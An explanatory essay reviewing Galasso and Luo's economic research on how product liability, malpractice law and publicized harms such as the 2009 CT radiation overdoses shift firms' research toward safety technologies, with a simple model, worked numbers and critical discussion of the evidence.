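# Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo on how liability and public attention to harm drive safety innovation

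## The question Galasso and Luo ask, and their basic model

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo are economists at the University of Toronto (Luo previously taught at Harvard Business School) who study what leads firms to invent. In a series of papers that began in 2016, they ask how the risks of harming people and of having to pay for the harm change which new products firms develop. Most of their evidence comes from medical devices, and their best-known case is the CT scanner, an X-ray machine that produces cross-sectional images of the body.

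A tort is an action that causes harm or loss and makes the person who commits it legally liable, which means they have a duty to pay for that harm. Product liability places this duty on producers, and sometimes on their suppliers, when a defective product injures someone, while medical malpractice law covers negligence by physicians. Tort law is meant to compensate victims and to deter people from causing injuries. The payments can be very large. General Motors, an example in Galasso and Luo's *Punishing Robots* (2019), paid about $2.5 billion in penalties and settlements over faulty ignition switches linked to 124 deaths.

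Many lawyers and economists think that liability on this scale holds innovation back. Michael Porter, a scholar of business strategy, wrote in a 1990 book that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation", and called for an overhaul of the whole system. In what legal scholars call the chilling effect, firms that fear large damages awards decline to develop new and riskier technologies, even ones that might be better than the customary product. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) adds an argument about medicine from the legal literature. Courts judge doctors partly by customary practice, so a doctor who adopts something new is more exposed to liability than one who does what other doctors do.

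In *The Competitive Advantage of Nations*, a Harvard Business Review article that shares the book's title, Porter (1990) urged governments to enforce strict safety standards, arguing that these push companies to improve quality and upgrade their technology, provided the regulatory process is quick. Porter's complaint seems to have been about the size and unpredictability of court awards, not about pressure for safety as such.

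For a long time there was little evidence either way. In 1991 Huber and Litan brought together experts on the five sectors where liability seemed likely to matter most. These experts relied mainly on surveys and case histories and were far from a consensus, as Galasso and Luo recount. Rose-Ackerman (1994), in *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, called the effect on innovation "inconclusive" despite many convincing anecdotes. The one large-sample study of the period, by Viscusi and Moore in 1993, was evidence against Porter's view. Among large US manufacturers in the 1980s, higher liability insurance costs were associated with more research spending when those costs were low or moderate. The relationship turned negative only where the costs were very high.

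One possible reason for that pattern is that some inventions exist to prevent harm. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) define a risk-mitigating technology as an innovation that lowers the probability of a harmful event or the severity of its consequences. Safety caps on medicine bottles keep children from swallowing the pills. Syringes with retractable needles protect nurses from contaminated blood, and seatbelts and airbags make car crashes less deadly. A new procedure can also count, such as a checklist that helps surgeons avoid mistakes. Safety often comes at the expense of something else that buyers want. A speed limiter on a motorcycle, for example, prevents serious accidents but takes away some of the fun. Still, a firm that fears lawsuits has a reason to develop these technologies, and the simple story that liability chills innovation leaves that reason out.

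### The model

*Punishing Robots* contains the simplest version of the model. A firm sells a product that uses an old technology, O, and considers developing a new one, N. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe each technology. The first, b, is the profit the firm expects from it before liability costs. The second, r, is the probability that a product using it injures someone.

An injury costs the firm H on average. This figure combines the chance that the victim sues with what the firm can expect to lose if that happens. H stays above zero even for a fully insured firm, because a lawsuit uses up employees' time and damages the firm's reputation. (The same holds for doctors. Galasso and Luo cite an analysis of 40,916 insured physicians in which the average physician spends 50.7 months, about 11 percent of a forty-year career, with an open malpractice claim.) The expected profit from a technology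 is therefore

b − rH

Research may fail. The firm chooses how hard to try, x, which is also its probability of success, and pays x²/2 for it, so that each further increase in the odds costs more than the one before. If the research succeeds, the firm earns the profit from N. If not, it goes on earning the profit from O. Its expected payoff is

x(bN − rN·H) + (1 − x)(bO − rO·H) − x²/2

A small increase in x gains the firm the difference between the two profits. It also costs x, the derivative of x²/2. The firm does best where gain and cost are equal, and collecting terms gives

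x* = (bN − bO) + (rO − rN)H

If this is negative, the firm does no research on the idea. The term in the first brackets is the new technology's commercial advantage, which liability does not affect. The second term is its safety advantage multiplied by the cost of an injury. When H rises, research increases on technologies safer than the current one and decreases on riskier ones.

In an invented example, the old technology has bO = 0.5 and rO = 0.3. One new idea is safer but slightly less profitable (bN = 0.45, rN = 0.1), so its x* is −0.05 + 0.2H. Another is riskier but much more profitable (bN = 0.8, rN = 0.5), so its x* is 0.3 − 0.2H.

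| Cost of an injury, H | Research on the safer idea | Research on the riskier idea | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Without liability, nobody works on the safer idea. It attracts research only once H passes 0.25, and that research reaches 0.15 at H = 1. The riskier idea loses two thirds of its research as H rises from 0 to 1, and would lose all of it at H = 1.5. Liability most affects ideas that offer only a modest commercial gain. A very profitable idea goes ahead despite liability unless it is extremely dangerous.

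The sum in the last column falls slightly and then stays constant, but this pattern depends on the numbers chosen. Suppose the old product had been much more dangerous, with rO = 0.6. Both new ideas would then be safer than it, and at H = 0.5 research on them would be 0.20 and 0.35, a total of 0.55, compared with 0.30 without liability. So the model predicts how liability changes the direction of research but not, in general, how it changes the total amount. It also doesn't show whether the extra safety research is worth its cost to society, a question Galasso and Luo set aside.

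For simplicity, the model assumes that an injury costs the firm the same whether the product is old or new, which favours Galasso and Luo's side of the argument with Porter. Critics of the liability system dispute this assumption. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, courts handle uncertainty badly and are especially hard on new products, so liability often blocks innovations that would have reduced accidents. In the model, this would mean a separate and larger H for the new technology. The safer idea in the table has a third of the old product's risk, so an injury from it would have to cost the firm more than three times as much before liability counted against it. For an idea only slightly safer than the old product, a slightly higher cost per injury would be enough.

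### When the buyer bears the risk, or only fears it

The formula for x* is the same when someone other than the inventor faces the lawsuit. In the earlier model in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, physicians bear the liability and inventors sell to them. A physician weighs the benefit to the patient, b, against the expected malpractice cost, rH, and will pay more for a new device the more it improves this balance. The inventor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and so captures the full value of the improvement.

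High liability then discourages physicians from using risky devices with large benefits for patients, which is the chilling effect. It also leads them to adopt safe devices with limited benefits to avoid suits, which Galasso and Luo call defensive adoption. A reform that caps malpractice damages weakens both effects, so data are needed to determine its net effect on invention. Galasso and Luo expected such reforms to reduce invention mainly in fields where malpractice claims are common, because physicians there are more likely to buy new devices for defensive reasons. They tested this in the first of their studies of liability law.

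In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* the buyer is a hospital, and Galasso and Luo write H = pC + L. p is the perceived probability that radiation from a scan will cause cancer, C is the cost of that cancer to the patient (which the hospital at least partly cares about), and L is the expected cost of malpractice disputes. Alarming news raises p and may raise L, so H can rise and research can change direction even if the law and the true danger of the machines stay the same.

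Perceived risk matches true risk only loosely. People tend to overestimate rare dangers, particularly well-publicized ones. Bad news also changes their views more when they knew less beforehand. A couple of deaths can transform opinion about driverless cars but would hardly change anyone's view of a product with decades of accident statistics.

Galasso and Luo also analyze the total amount of innovation in more detail in the 2019 working paper. They assume that new ideas arrive at random, with every combination of quality and risk between 0 and 1 equally likely, so the average idea has a risk of 1/2. If the old product is riskier than that, a rise in H makes the average new idea look better by comparison, and they prove that both the adoption of new products and total research go up. If the old product is perfectly safe, no idea can be safer, so a rise in H can only discourage research. More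 generally, they conclude that greater fear of a product is likely to increase total innovation only where existing products are far less safe than science allows.

The condition is less exact than it looks. The threshold of 1/2 comes from the assumption that all combinations are equally likely. In the main text, Galasso and Luo claim that total innovation falls whenever products are already close to the safest that is feasible, but their appendix proves only that the effect could go either way below the threshold. The model also treats quality and risk as unrelated, which doesn't fit well with the example of the motorcycle and its speed limiter. If safer designs are usually worse in other respects, there is less room for profitable safety research than the model assumes. The intuition still holds, and I think it is the model's most useful result after the formula itself, but nobody could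 use it to calculate a number for a real industry.

### Which safety technologies pay

Making a product safer can earn a firm money in two ways. Customers may pay more for it, and the firm may face fewer or cheaper lawsuits. In *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2023) sort risk-mitigating technologies by whether they have one, both or neither of these effects. They call those with neither effect "ineffective" and advise firms not to develop them in most cases.

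Defensive technologies protect the firm in court but do little to increase sales. Galasso and Luo's example is the childproof medicine container. Such packaging clearly has legal value, since in 2018 the US Department of Justice pursued a claim against the drug company Dr. Reddy's Laboratories over blister packs that were not child resistant. But in surveys many adults, especially elderly and disabled people, find the containers too hard to open. The safer idea in the table above is a defensive technology, because it earns less than the old product and is worth developing only because of H.

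Differentiating technologies, by contrast, attract customers but help little in a lawsuit. Surgeons and hospital administrators credit surgical robots with greater precision and fewer complications, but Galasso and Luo counted 253 federal product liability cases related to Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci robot, between 2009 and 2022. They think that robots are easier targets for lawsuits than devices with decades-old safety standards, and that when something goes wrong it is hard to tell whether the surgeon or the design was at fault. Galasso and Luo's own material therefore gives some support to the critics' point about new products.

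Core technologies do both. The medical supplier Becton Dickinson sold syringes with retractable and shielded needles, which reduce health workers' exposure to HIV and hepatitis C and therefore the manufacturer's legal risk. The syringes sold well enough that the company built its whole technology strategy around the safety of health workers.

A technology can move from one class to another. For example, Johnson & Johnson, a leader in childproof containers, is a founding sponsor of a charity that teaches parents to store medicines safely, and parents who worry more about poisoning may mind the awkward cap less. When hospitals are the buyers, legal risk alone can make a device a core technology, even if patients don't notice it. This happens when the device protects the hospital from lawsuits, which makes it worth more to the hospital, and also protects the manufacturer.

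### How to measure the effect

Galasso and Luo mostly use difference-in-differences to estimate how a scare or a change in the law affects invention. This method compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose that after a scare, patents on a machine's safety features rise from 10 a year to 18, while patents on its other features rise from 20 to 22. The estimated effect is 8 − 2 = 6 patents a year. Subtracting the 2 removes changes common to both groups, such as a general boom in patenting.

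This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the scare. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups moved in parallel in the years before it. The scare must also leave the comparison group unaffected, and the model gives reason to doubt that it does. A firm with a fixed budget may move engineers from other features to safety, and fear of the product may also reduce research on those other features. The method then counts the fall in other research as part of the rise in safety research. In the table above, as H goes from 0 to 1, research on the safer idea rises by 0.15 and research on the riskier one falls by 0.20. A difference-in-differences estimate would be 0.35, although total research falls by 0.05.

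## How reports of CT overdoses changed device research

In August 2009 a patient contacted Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles about patches of hair loss after a CT scan. The complaint first alerted the hospital that something was wrong, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The patient's scan was a brain perfusion scan, which shows blood flow in the brain and helps doctors diagnose strokes. Staff had changed the scanner's settings the year before to make the blood flow easier to see, and the machine had been overdosing patients ever since. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues radiation alert after CT brain perfusion overexposure* reports a dose to the head of 3 to 4 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation), when the expected maximum was 0.5 gray.

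On October 8 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, warned hospitals that 206 patients had received up to eight times the normal dose. A week later Walt Bogdanich of the *New York Times* reported the overdoses and the case of a two-year-old boy in Northern California, whose scan had lasted 68 minutes instead of a few. The newspaper published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. Congress held a hearing in February 2010 and discussed a bill to require certification for machine operators, but never passed it.

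By October 2010 the FDA knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, all scanned on machines from GE Healthcare or Toshiba. FDA's *Safety Investigation of CT Brain Perfusion Scans* (2010) explains that inspectors found no violations by either company and that the scanners did not overexpose anyone when hospitals followed the manufacturers' specifications. Galasso and Luo recount in Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* that the courts also cleared the manufacturers.

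After most accidents, a recall or a new law could itself change what firms invent. After the CT overdoses, users' perception of the risk changed, but the scanners stayed on the market and the liability rules stayed the same. Galasso and Luo therefore treat the episode as a test of whether public fear can redirect research "even without changes in liability or regulation". Their model predicts that it can shift research towards safer technologies.

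### Evidence that perception changed

Surveys suggest that people became more worried. In 2002, 3 percent of patients believed that a CT scan raises the lifetime risk of cancer, as did 9 percent of emergency physicians and 47 percent of radiologists. About three quarters of the doctors in both groups underestimated the dose. In a 2010 survey, 25 percent of patients believed that a scan raises the risk. By 2012, almost all the physicians in another survey knew that a head scan might cause cancer, and only 25 percent underestimated the dose.

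These surveys, which Galasso and Luo collected from the medical literature, covered different people and were eight to ten years apart. Some of the change may have come before the scandal. Brenner and Hall, for example, described CT as "an increasing source of radiation exposure" in the title of a 2007 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. News coverage and Google searches, which both increased after late 2009, are better evidence on timing.

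Some specialists thought the public had become too afraid of radiation from CT scans. The medical physicist Cynthia McCollough pointed out that a typical chest scan gives about as much radiation as a year's exposure to radon gas in the average home. Galasso and Luo's analysis doesn't depend on whether the fear was excessive.

### Patents

The US patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses, and 140 of these cover equipment for radiation diagnosis. Galasso and Luo classed eight as risk-mitigating. They chose five because their descriptions concern matters such as shielding, exposure control and fault detection, then added the three broader subclasses above them. These eight contain 234 patents applied for from 2005 to 2015. The other 132 subclasses, which contain 4,328 patents on other features of the same kinds of machine, serve as the comparison group.

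From 2010 on, safety patents rose by an average of 1.78 a year in each subclass relative to the comparison group. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time (p = 0.029). Galasso and Luo estimate that each safety subclass would otherwise have averaged 1.63 patents a year, so the increase is about 110 percent. The absolute increase is small, at around 14 extra patents a year across all eight subclasses.

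Part of the estimated increase could reflect a fall in other research. Patenting in the comparison group stayed level, which makes a large fall less likely, but that patenting might have grown without the scandal. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the analysis with more distant comparison groups, including diagnostic devices that don't use radiation (such as MRI and ultrasound machines) and medical implants. The estimated increase was then between 56 and 87 percent. In the strictest version, they excluded every firm that patents both implants and radiation safety, which removed more than half of the safety patents. The estimated increase was still 36 percent (p = 0.073).

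The result doesn't seem to depend on the choice of subclasses either. When Galasso and Luo instead selected subclasses by searching patent titles for phrases such as "dose control" and "low-dose", they found increases of 1.5 to 1.8 patents a year. *Online Appendices* (Galasso and Luo 2020), which accompanies the version that *Management Science* published in 2021, reports the same estimates as the 2019 working paper for these checks and for the stricter comparison groups.

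Safety patents fell slightly in 2009 and 2010, then grew each year relative to the comparison group, but the difference became statistically significant only in 2013. Some delay is expected because research takes time, but over three years other causes could also have contributed. The affected group also had only eight subclasses, so a few with many patents could account for much of the result.

### New products

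Firms cannot or do not patent some improvements, so Galasso and Luo also counted applications for 510(k) clearance, the less demanding US route to market for medical devices. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. The FDA gives each type of device a product code. Galasso and Luo compared 19 codes for diagnostic devices that emit radiation (1,242 applications between 2005 and 2017) with 1,458 codes for other devices of the same regulatory class.

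Applications for the radiation devices rose by 1.25 per code per year relative to the others, or about 30 percent (p = 0.07). Applications whose summaries mention the word "dose" accounted for 1.09 of that increase, and the change in the rest was close to zero.

Firms might have started mentioning dose in applications for products they would have launched anyway. The FDA took longer to approve radiation devices from late 2009, apparently because it examined them more closely, and this gave firms a reason to mention dose. If they did so, applications that don't mention dose should have become rarer. The estimated change in those applications is slightly positive, but it is too imprecise to rule this explanation out.

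### Alerts and iterative reconstruction

Galasso and Luo describe two kinds of safety technology that CT makers introduced after the scandal. The first was a set of cheap additions to existing scanners. Makers added dose displays, alerts for doses above a set threshold and software to record doses, and they redesigned the instructions for certain scans. Much of this work followed standards that the manufacturers' trade association issued from October 2010. Cedars-Sinai's chief executive had asked for similar features in a document sent to the FDA just after the disclosure.

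The other was a different way of computing the image. A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and detectors on the far side record how much gets through. A computer then computes a picture of the tissue from these measurements. For over thirty years the standard method was filtered back projection, which does this in a single pass. It sharpens the measurements from each angle with a filter, spreads them back across the image along the paths the rays took, and adds up the results.

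Filtered back projection is fast, but its image quality depends on the radiation dose. X-rays reach the detector as individual photons, and their number fluctuates at random. The fewer the photons, the larger these fluctuations are relative to the signal. Cutting the number of photons to a quarter doubles the relative noise. The method can barely distinguish noise from tissue, and the filter that brings out fine detail also amplifies the noise. The patient therefore has to receive more radiation to get a cleaner image with equally fine detail.

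Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the image. The computer calculates what the detectors would have recorded if the guess were correct, compares this with the real measurements, corrects the image, and repeats until the calculated and real measurements nearly match. Because the computer simulates the scan, the calculation can include a model of the noise, and a further step removes noise from the image in each round. This means a scan with far less radiation can still produce a usable image.

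*The evolution of image reconstruction for CT* (Willemink and Noël, 2018) traces iterative reconstruction to 1970 and reports that the first CT scanners used a version of it. Computers then took about 45 minutes to reconstruct a single slice this way, compared with 30 seconds for filtered back projection, so manufacturers shelved the method until cheap graphics processors made it practical.

Galasso and Luo say that it can cut doses by up to 90 percent, though typical reductions are smaller. Willemink and Noël give a range of 23 to 76 percent for reductions that preserve image quality. According to the filing reproduced in Innolitics' *ASIR-V* (2014), GE claimed reductions of 50 to 82 percent for a later version, based on tests with artificial objects in place of patients.

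The method was slower, however, and it made images look smooth and artificial. By one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. Many products were hybrids that kept a single back projection and used repeated correction only to clean up the data before that step and the image after it. The full method reduced noise further, but its long computing times and blotchy images limited its use in hospitals, as *Deep learning–based reconstruction may improve non-contrast cerebral CT imaging* explains.

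An alert might well have stopped the error at Cedars-Sinai. Iterative reconstruction lowers the dose of ordinary, correctly performed scans, but it would not have stopped the error, because a scanner with the wrong settings can overdose a patient whichever method turns the data into a picture. Manufacturers still promoted it heavily, which fits Galasso and Luo's view that they were responding to a general fear of radiation as well as fixing the fault that caused the accidents.

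Of the CT applications submitted to the FDA after 2010, 66 offered iterative reconstruction, and 38 of those mentioned dose reduction. None of the other 118 mentioned it. But the patent results probably provide little evidence about this technology, because none of the eight safety subclasses is for image reconstruction. Many of the relevant patents may be in the comparison group or outside the data.

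A bigger problem is that iterative reconstruction returned before the scandal. GE released its first version in 2008, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. In May 2009, five months before the FDA's warning, AuntMinnie's *ASIR reconstruction sharpens images, slices abdominal CT dose* called the method "a hot topic in CT imaging this year". Galasso and Luo say GE adopted it in 2010, probably because they looked for it in the summaries of FDA applications.

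The overdoses therefore can't explain why GE brought the method back, though they may explain why hospitals wanted it. Some months after the disclosure, only about 330 scanners were running GE's software, and Diagnostic Imaging described hospitals as slow to adopt it. Two industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that manufacturers had always worked on reducing doses, but before the accidents doctors mainly wanted to "see more stuff". Still, computing was getting cheaper and GE was already advertising the method, so it would have spread to some extent anyway. Comparing CT scanners with other devices can't separate this trend from the effect of the overdoses, because the other devices had no similar technology ready to adopt.

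The long wait also matters for how far the result applies elsewhere. Much safer CT scanners were already technically possible in 2009, which met the model's condition for a rise in total innovation. In a 2021 interview, *The rise of risk-mitigating technologies*, Galasso adds the condition that legal and regulatory uncertainty was "relatively contained".

### Fewer scans, newer scanners

Galasso and Luo find that users ordered fewer scans and wanted safer machines, as would be expected if they had become more afraid of radiation. In data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, the number of high-radiation procedures fell by about 20 percent after 2010, compared either with ordinary X-rays or with MRI and ultrasound. The fall was larger in California and Alabama, where the FDA had investigated six hospitals. The rate at which hospitals and clinics replaced or substantially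 upgraded CT scanners also rose by about 25 percent relative to chest X-ray machines, and it rose most at those six hospitals.

The two findings are more convincing together than separately. A cut in insurance payments could explain fewer scans but would hardly encourage hospitals to buy new scanners. Galasso and Luo also found no relative fall in Medicare payments for high-radiation procedures. Lower scanner prices could explain the purchases, but the one source they found shows prices rising throughout the period.

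Both results have weak points. Most of the fall in procedures came in 2012 or later. Galasso and Luo cite Lee and Levy on the role of fear, but the title of Lee and Levy's 2012 article attributes the slowdown in American imaging to a "combination of policies." The equipment data begin in 2008, too late to show whether CT upgrades were already pulling ahead. In other rich countries, CT use did not fall relative to MRI. Either American news coverage or American health policy could explain the difference.

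### Which firms responded

GE, Siemens, Toshiba, Philips and Hitachi dominated the market. In the working paper, Galasso and Luo report that these five companies increased their safety patenting by 280 percent after the scandal, compared with 110 percent for smaller firms and other patent holders. But in the published abstract, they describe firms as "similarly responsive" in patenting. The underlying estimates support the later wording. The estimated increase was 0.217 patents per firm, subclass and year for the large companies and 0.146 for the rest, a difference smaller than the margins of error.

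Large firms appear to have led in bringing products to market. Their applications for radiation devices rose by 60 percent, compared with a statistically uncertain 31 percent for smaller firms. Large and small firms added alerts and dose displays at a similar rate, but large firms were faster to add iterative reconstruction. Among the five, GE and Siemens came first in Galasso and Luo's data, in 2010, followed by Toshiba and Philips in 2011 and Hitachi, the smallest, in 2015.

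Galasso and Luo argue that a firm with a large market share has more reason to act because it bears more of the liability and reputational damage when a whole type of product comes under suspicion. It can also use the same safety research in many products and sell them to many kinds of customer. Siemens and Philips responded although their scanners were not involved in the accidents, which fits this account. Galasso and Luo don't test these reasons against simpler ones, such as bigger research budgets.

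The scandal did not damage the leading firms for long. Their share of the American market grew between 2011 and 2013, even though more firms were applying to sell radiation devices. A company at fault usually loses market share in a product recall, but here there was no recall, and the press blamed the hospitals' errors from the start.

### Other explanations

Regulators may have pushed manufacturers towards safety. In its *Letter to the Medical Imaging Technology Alliance Regarding CT Recommendations* (2010), the FDA asked for a warning before any scan likely to deliver 1 gray or more, along with clearer settings, training and manuals. It did not ask for iterative reconstruction. Galasso and Luo conclude that regulation can explain the warnings but not the more radical change. Medical associations' advice gave them little reason to revise that conclusion, since it mostly concerned how hospitals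 should train technicians and review their procedures.

But the FDA's pressure went beyond this letter. In 2010 the agency began its *Initiative to Reduce Unnecessary Radiation Exposure from Medical Imaging*, which promotes the lowest dose that still gives an adequate image, and that March it held a two-day public meeting on how to improve the devices. The FDA lists both the accidents and a national report on rising radiation exposure among its reasons for the initiative, so some of this pressure would probably have come without the scandal.

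Manufacturers' fear of lawsuits is the hardest explanation to rule out, even though the legal rules had not changed. A patient filed a class action against the hospital and GE on October 19, eleven days after the FDA's warning, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Class-action lawsuit hits Cedars-Sinai, GE over CT dose*. The claims against GE included strict product liability, which does not require proof of negligence, according to Health Imaging's *Suit filed against Cedars-Sinai, GE for brain perfusion radiation overexposure*. The courts later cleared GE, but the company could not have known at the time that they would.

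In a footnote to the working paper, Galasso and Luo concede that manufacturers may have thought their liability risk had risen. They reply that this can't explain iterative reconstruction, because liability risk depends closely on industry standards and regulation, which required only alerts and similar checks. This reply is not very strong. In American product liability law, meeting a standard helps a defendant but usually doesn't decide the case, and plaintiffs can argue that a safer design was available. Once GE sold software that allowed much lower doses, competitors without it were more vulnerable to that argument.

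In their 2023 article, Galasso and Luo give lawsuits a larger role. They write that the accidents "highlighted potential liability risk for CT scanner producers", and they class iterative reconstruction as a core technology, useful both for sales and in court. Hospitals also had legal reasons to buy safer scanners. The study is good evidence that a publicized scare can redirect research without a change in the law, but it can't separate the effect of fear of radiation from that of fear of lawsuits.

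## Three studies of legal exposure in medical technology

Several other studies look at liability itself, beginning with Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). They found that liability raised research spending relative to sales when liability costs were low or moderate, by 15 percent at the average cost in their sample. Liability was more closely linked to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes. Viscusi and Moore connect this difference with the growing importance of design defect claims, in which a plaintiff argues that the design itself made the product unsafe. A firm can protect itself against these claims with a better design.

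The study compares different firms over a few years, so something other than liability may explain the pattern. Drug companies, for example, do a lot of research and also face many lawsuits. Galasso and Luo look instead for events that changed liability for some inventors and not for others. Their results depend a good deal on whether liability fell on the doctors who use medical devices, the companies that supply the raw materials, or the manufacturers.

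### Caps on malpractice damages

Between 1985 and 2005, 25 US states introduced or removed caps on non-economic damages, which compensate victims for pain and suffering rather than lost wages or medical bills. Galasso and Luo compared patenting in each state with and without a cap, using the other states to account for national trends. With a cap in place, inventors applied for about 14 percent fewer medical device patents (later given as 15 percent). The median state without a cap had 28 such patents a year, so a cap would reduce that by about four.

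Inventors did less when liability fell, which is the opposite of a chilling effect. Galasso and Luo attribute this to a fall in defensive adoption. With a cap in place, doctors will pay less for devices that help them avoid lawsuits, such as an instrument for delivering a baby whose head is wedged deep in the pelvis during a caesarean. Any greater willingness to try risky devices was evidently too small to offset this.

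The pattern across medical fields supports this account. The fall was large in surgery and orthopaedics, where about one doctor in five faces a malpractice claim each year, but small and statistically insignificant in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3 percent do.

Caps also had little effect on the number of patents that later inventors cited least or most, which suggests that the total value of patents fell less than their number. In the model, doctors reject the worst devices whatever the legal rules. Among the best devices, a cap reduces demand for the safer ones but increases it for the riskier ones.

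It seems unlikely that states adopted caps for reasons that also affected device research. Most of the laws covered all torts, and some followed publicity about cases outside medicine, such as that of a woman who won over two million dollars from McDonald's after spilling hot coffee on herself. Patenting of non-medical measuring instruments did not change after states adopted caps. When Texas and Ohio removed their caps, device patenting rose by 48 and 63 patents a year relative to a weighted average of similar states. The timing fits less well, because in the six most inventive states that adopted a cap, a clear fall in device patenting appeared only after five or six years.

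The demand explanation has a more serious difficulty. Manufacturers sell devices nationwide, so a cap in one state should slightly discourage inventors everywhere, but Galasso and Luo found almost no effect outside the state that passed the law. They point out that many doctors are inventors themselves. Between 1990 and 1996, 19 percent of the device patents listed a licensed physician. The estimated fall was twice as large for these patents as for the rest, where it was not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence about doctors who invent for their own practice than about companies responding to a national market. In an industry whose users rarely invent, the effect could be much weaker.

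### The jaw implants and DuPont

Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints in the 1980s. The FDA approved its implant in 1983 and surgeons quickly adopted it, but some years later they noticed that the implants were breaking apart and patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer used in the implants.

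Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, count 651 lawsuits against DuPont by 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost the company over $40 million, or about $25,000 per claimant. Each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total sales for jaw implants were a few thousand dollars.

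Recipients of silicone breast implants were suing suppliers in the same years. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants (those that stay in the body for more than 30 days), and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as the main reason. These companies also supplied materials for pacemakers, heart valves and sutures, so the shortage affected manufacturers that made neither jaw nor breast implants. Some stockpiled what they could still buy. Witnesses told a Senate hearing in 1994 that the search for materials was taking money away from new products.

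A supplier facing a new risk would normally raise its price. Galasso and Luo's model shows why this can fail. Implant makers differ in how much the material is worth to them, from 0 to 1. Without liability, the supplier earns most at a price of 1/2, and half of them buy. If each unit sold also brings an expected legal cost of *l*, the best price becomes

(1 + *l*)/2

At *l* = 0.5 the price is 0.75 and only a quarter of the implant makers still buy. At *l* = 1 the price equals the most any of them would pay, and the supplier is better off leaving the market. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its sales, so its *l* was probably far above 1.

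It was also hard for suppliers to charge a special price to implant makers, who could often get the same polymer from wholesalers or other buyers. Some suppliers stayed in the market by requiring customers to insure themselves and to promise to cover any legal costs. But such a promise is worth little from a small company that goes bankrupt when the lawsuits arrive, as Vitek did. Negotiating these contracts with many small customers could also cost more than the sales were worth, and the two sides had to agree on how risky an implant was when this had become very hard to judge.

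In the formula for research effort, a manufacturer that fears lawsuits has a reason to develop a safer product. DuPont did not design the implants, so it could not make them safer and could only stop selling materials for them.

Galasso and Luo measured the damage by comparing patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices after 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. The suppliers' own research hardly declined, and the effect on polymer patents is not statistically significant in the published version of the study (Galasso and Luo, 2022). By one estimate, sales of polymers for implants were 0.005 percent of what other industries spent on polymers.

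Implant makers may also have feared lawsuits against themselves or expected patients to avoid implants. Galasso and Luo therefore compared American firms with foreign ones, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers, and found that implant patenting by American firms fell relative to that by foreign firms. This makes the shortage a more convincing cause, but not a conclusive one, because foreign firms probably sold less in the United States and so had less to fear from American courts and patients.

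Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which exempts suppliers from liability for implants as long as they take no part in designing, making, testing or distributing them. Implant patenting recovered, but only gradually and four to five years later, so the recovery may have had other causes. Patenting did not then rise above its old level relative to other devices, so the inventions missing from the early 1990s seem to have been lost rather than postponed. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting the harm that some of them would have done.

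### Device makers under mass litigation

Manufacturers control the design and earn the profits, so they have options that DuPont lacked. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (working paper 2024, journal version 2026), Galasso and Luo follow 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. They study multidistrict litigation, a US procedure that gathers many similar federal lawsuits before one judge for the pre-trial stage. About 96 percent of the cases are settled or dismissed at that stage. The data contain 37 of these litigations, with 215,483 individual cases against 16 of the firms. The litigations involved only 28 of the 2,089 device types the firms sold.

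A firm that patients sued at some point over a type of device had a 37 percent chance of applying to the FDA with a new product of that type in a year without litigation. During litigation, the chance fell by about 15 percentage points, or 40 percent. For other firms selling the same type of device, it fell by about 6 points, which Galasso and Luo describe as half the defendants' decline, although it is closer to two fifths.

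A typical litigation lasts seven years, and the rate of new products returned to its earlier level around the second year after it ended. The rate stayed low until the end of even the longer cases, when new products should have started to reappear sooner if firms had only needed time to develop something safer. Galasso and Luo suspect that defendants were waiting for the litigation to end, because plaintiffs can point to a redesign as a sign that the original was defective. States differ on whether courts admit a redesign as evidence, but lawyers advise caution about changing a product during a lawsuit, and industry insiders told Galasso and Luo that they worry about a redesign being used this way.

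The firms became slightly more likely to launch less closely related products in the same medical specialty, perhaps because they moved staff and money there. In the technologies under litigation, they delayed products but continued their research and did not patent less. The share of their patents that mentioned safety or problems such as errors and failures rose by 1.7 percentage points during litigation, then returned to its old level. Across all the firms' device patents, this share is 6.6 percent.

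Later devices also appear to have been safer. Galasso and Luo measure this with adverse event reports, which are reports to the FDA that a device malfunctioned or was associated with an injury or death. Devices introduced during litigation had fewer reports than those introduced before it. The share of reports involving injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation, and 47 points lower for those introduced afterwards, than for devices introduced before it.

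These numbers should be interpreted cautiously because there are no data on how often doctors used each device. A company with a damaged reputation may sell fewer devices, which alone would reduce the number of reports. The share of reports that are serious doesn't depend on sales in the same way, but it would fall if doctors stopped using a device on their sickest patients or if firms in court became more careful to report minor malfunctions.

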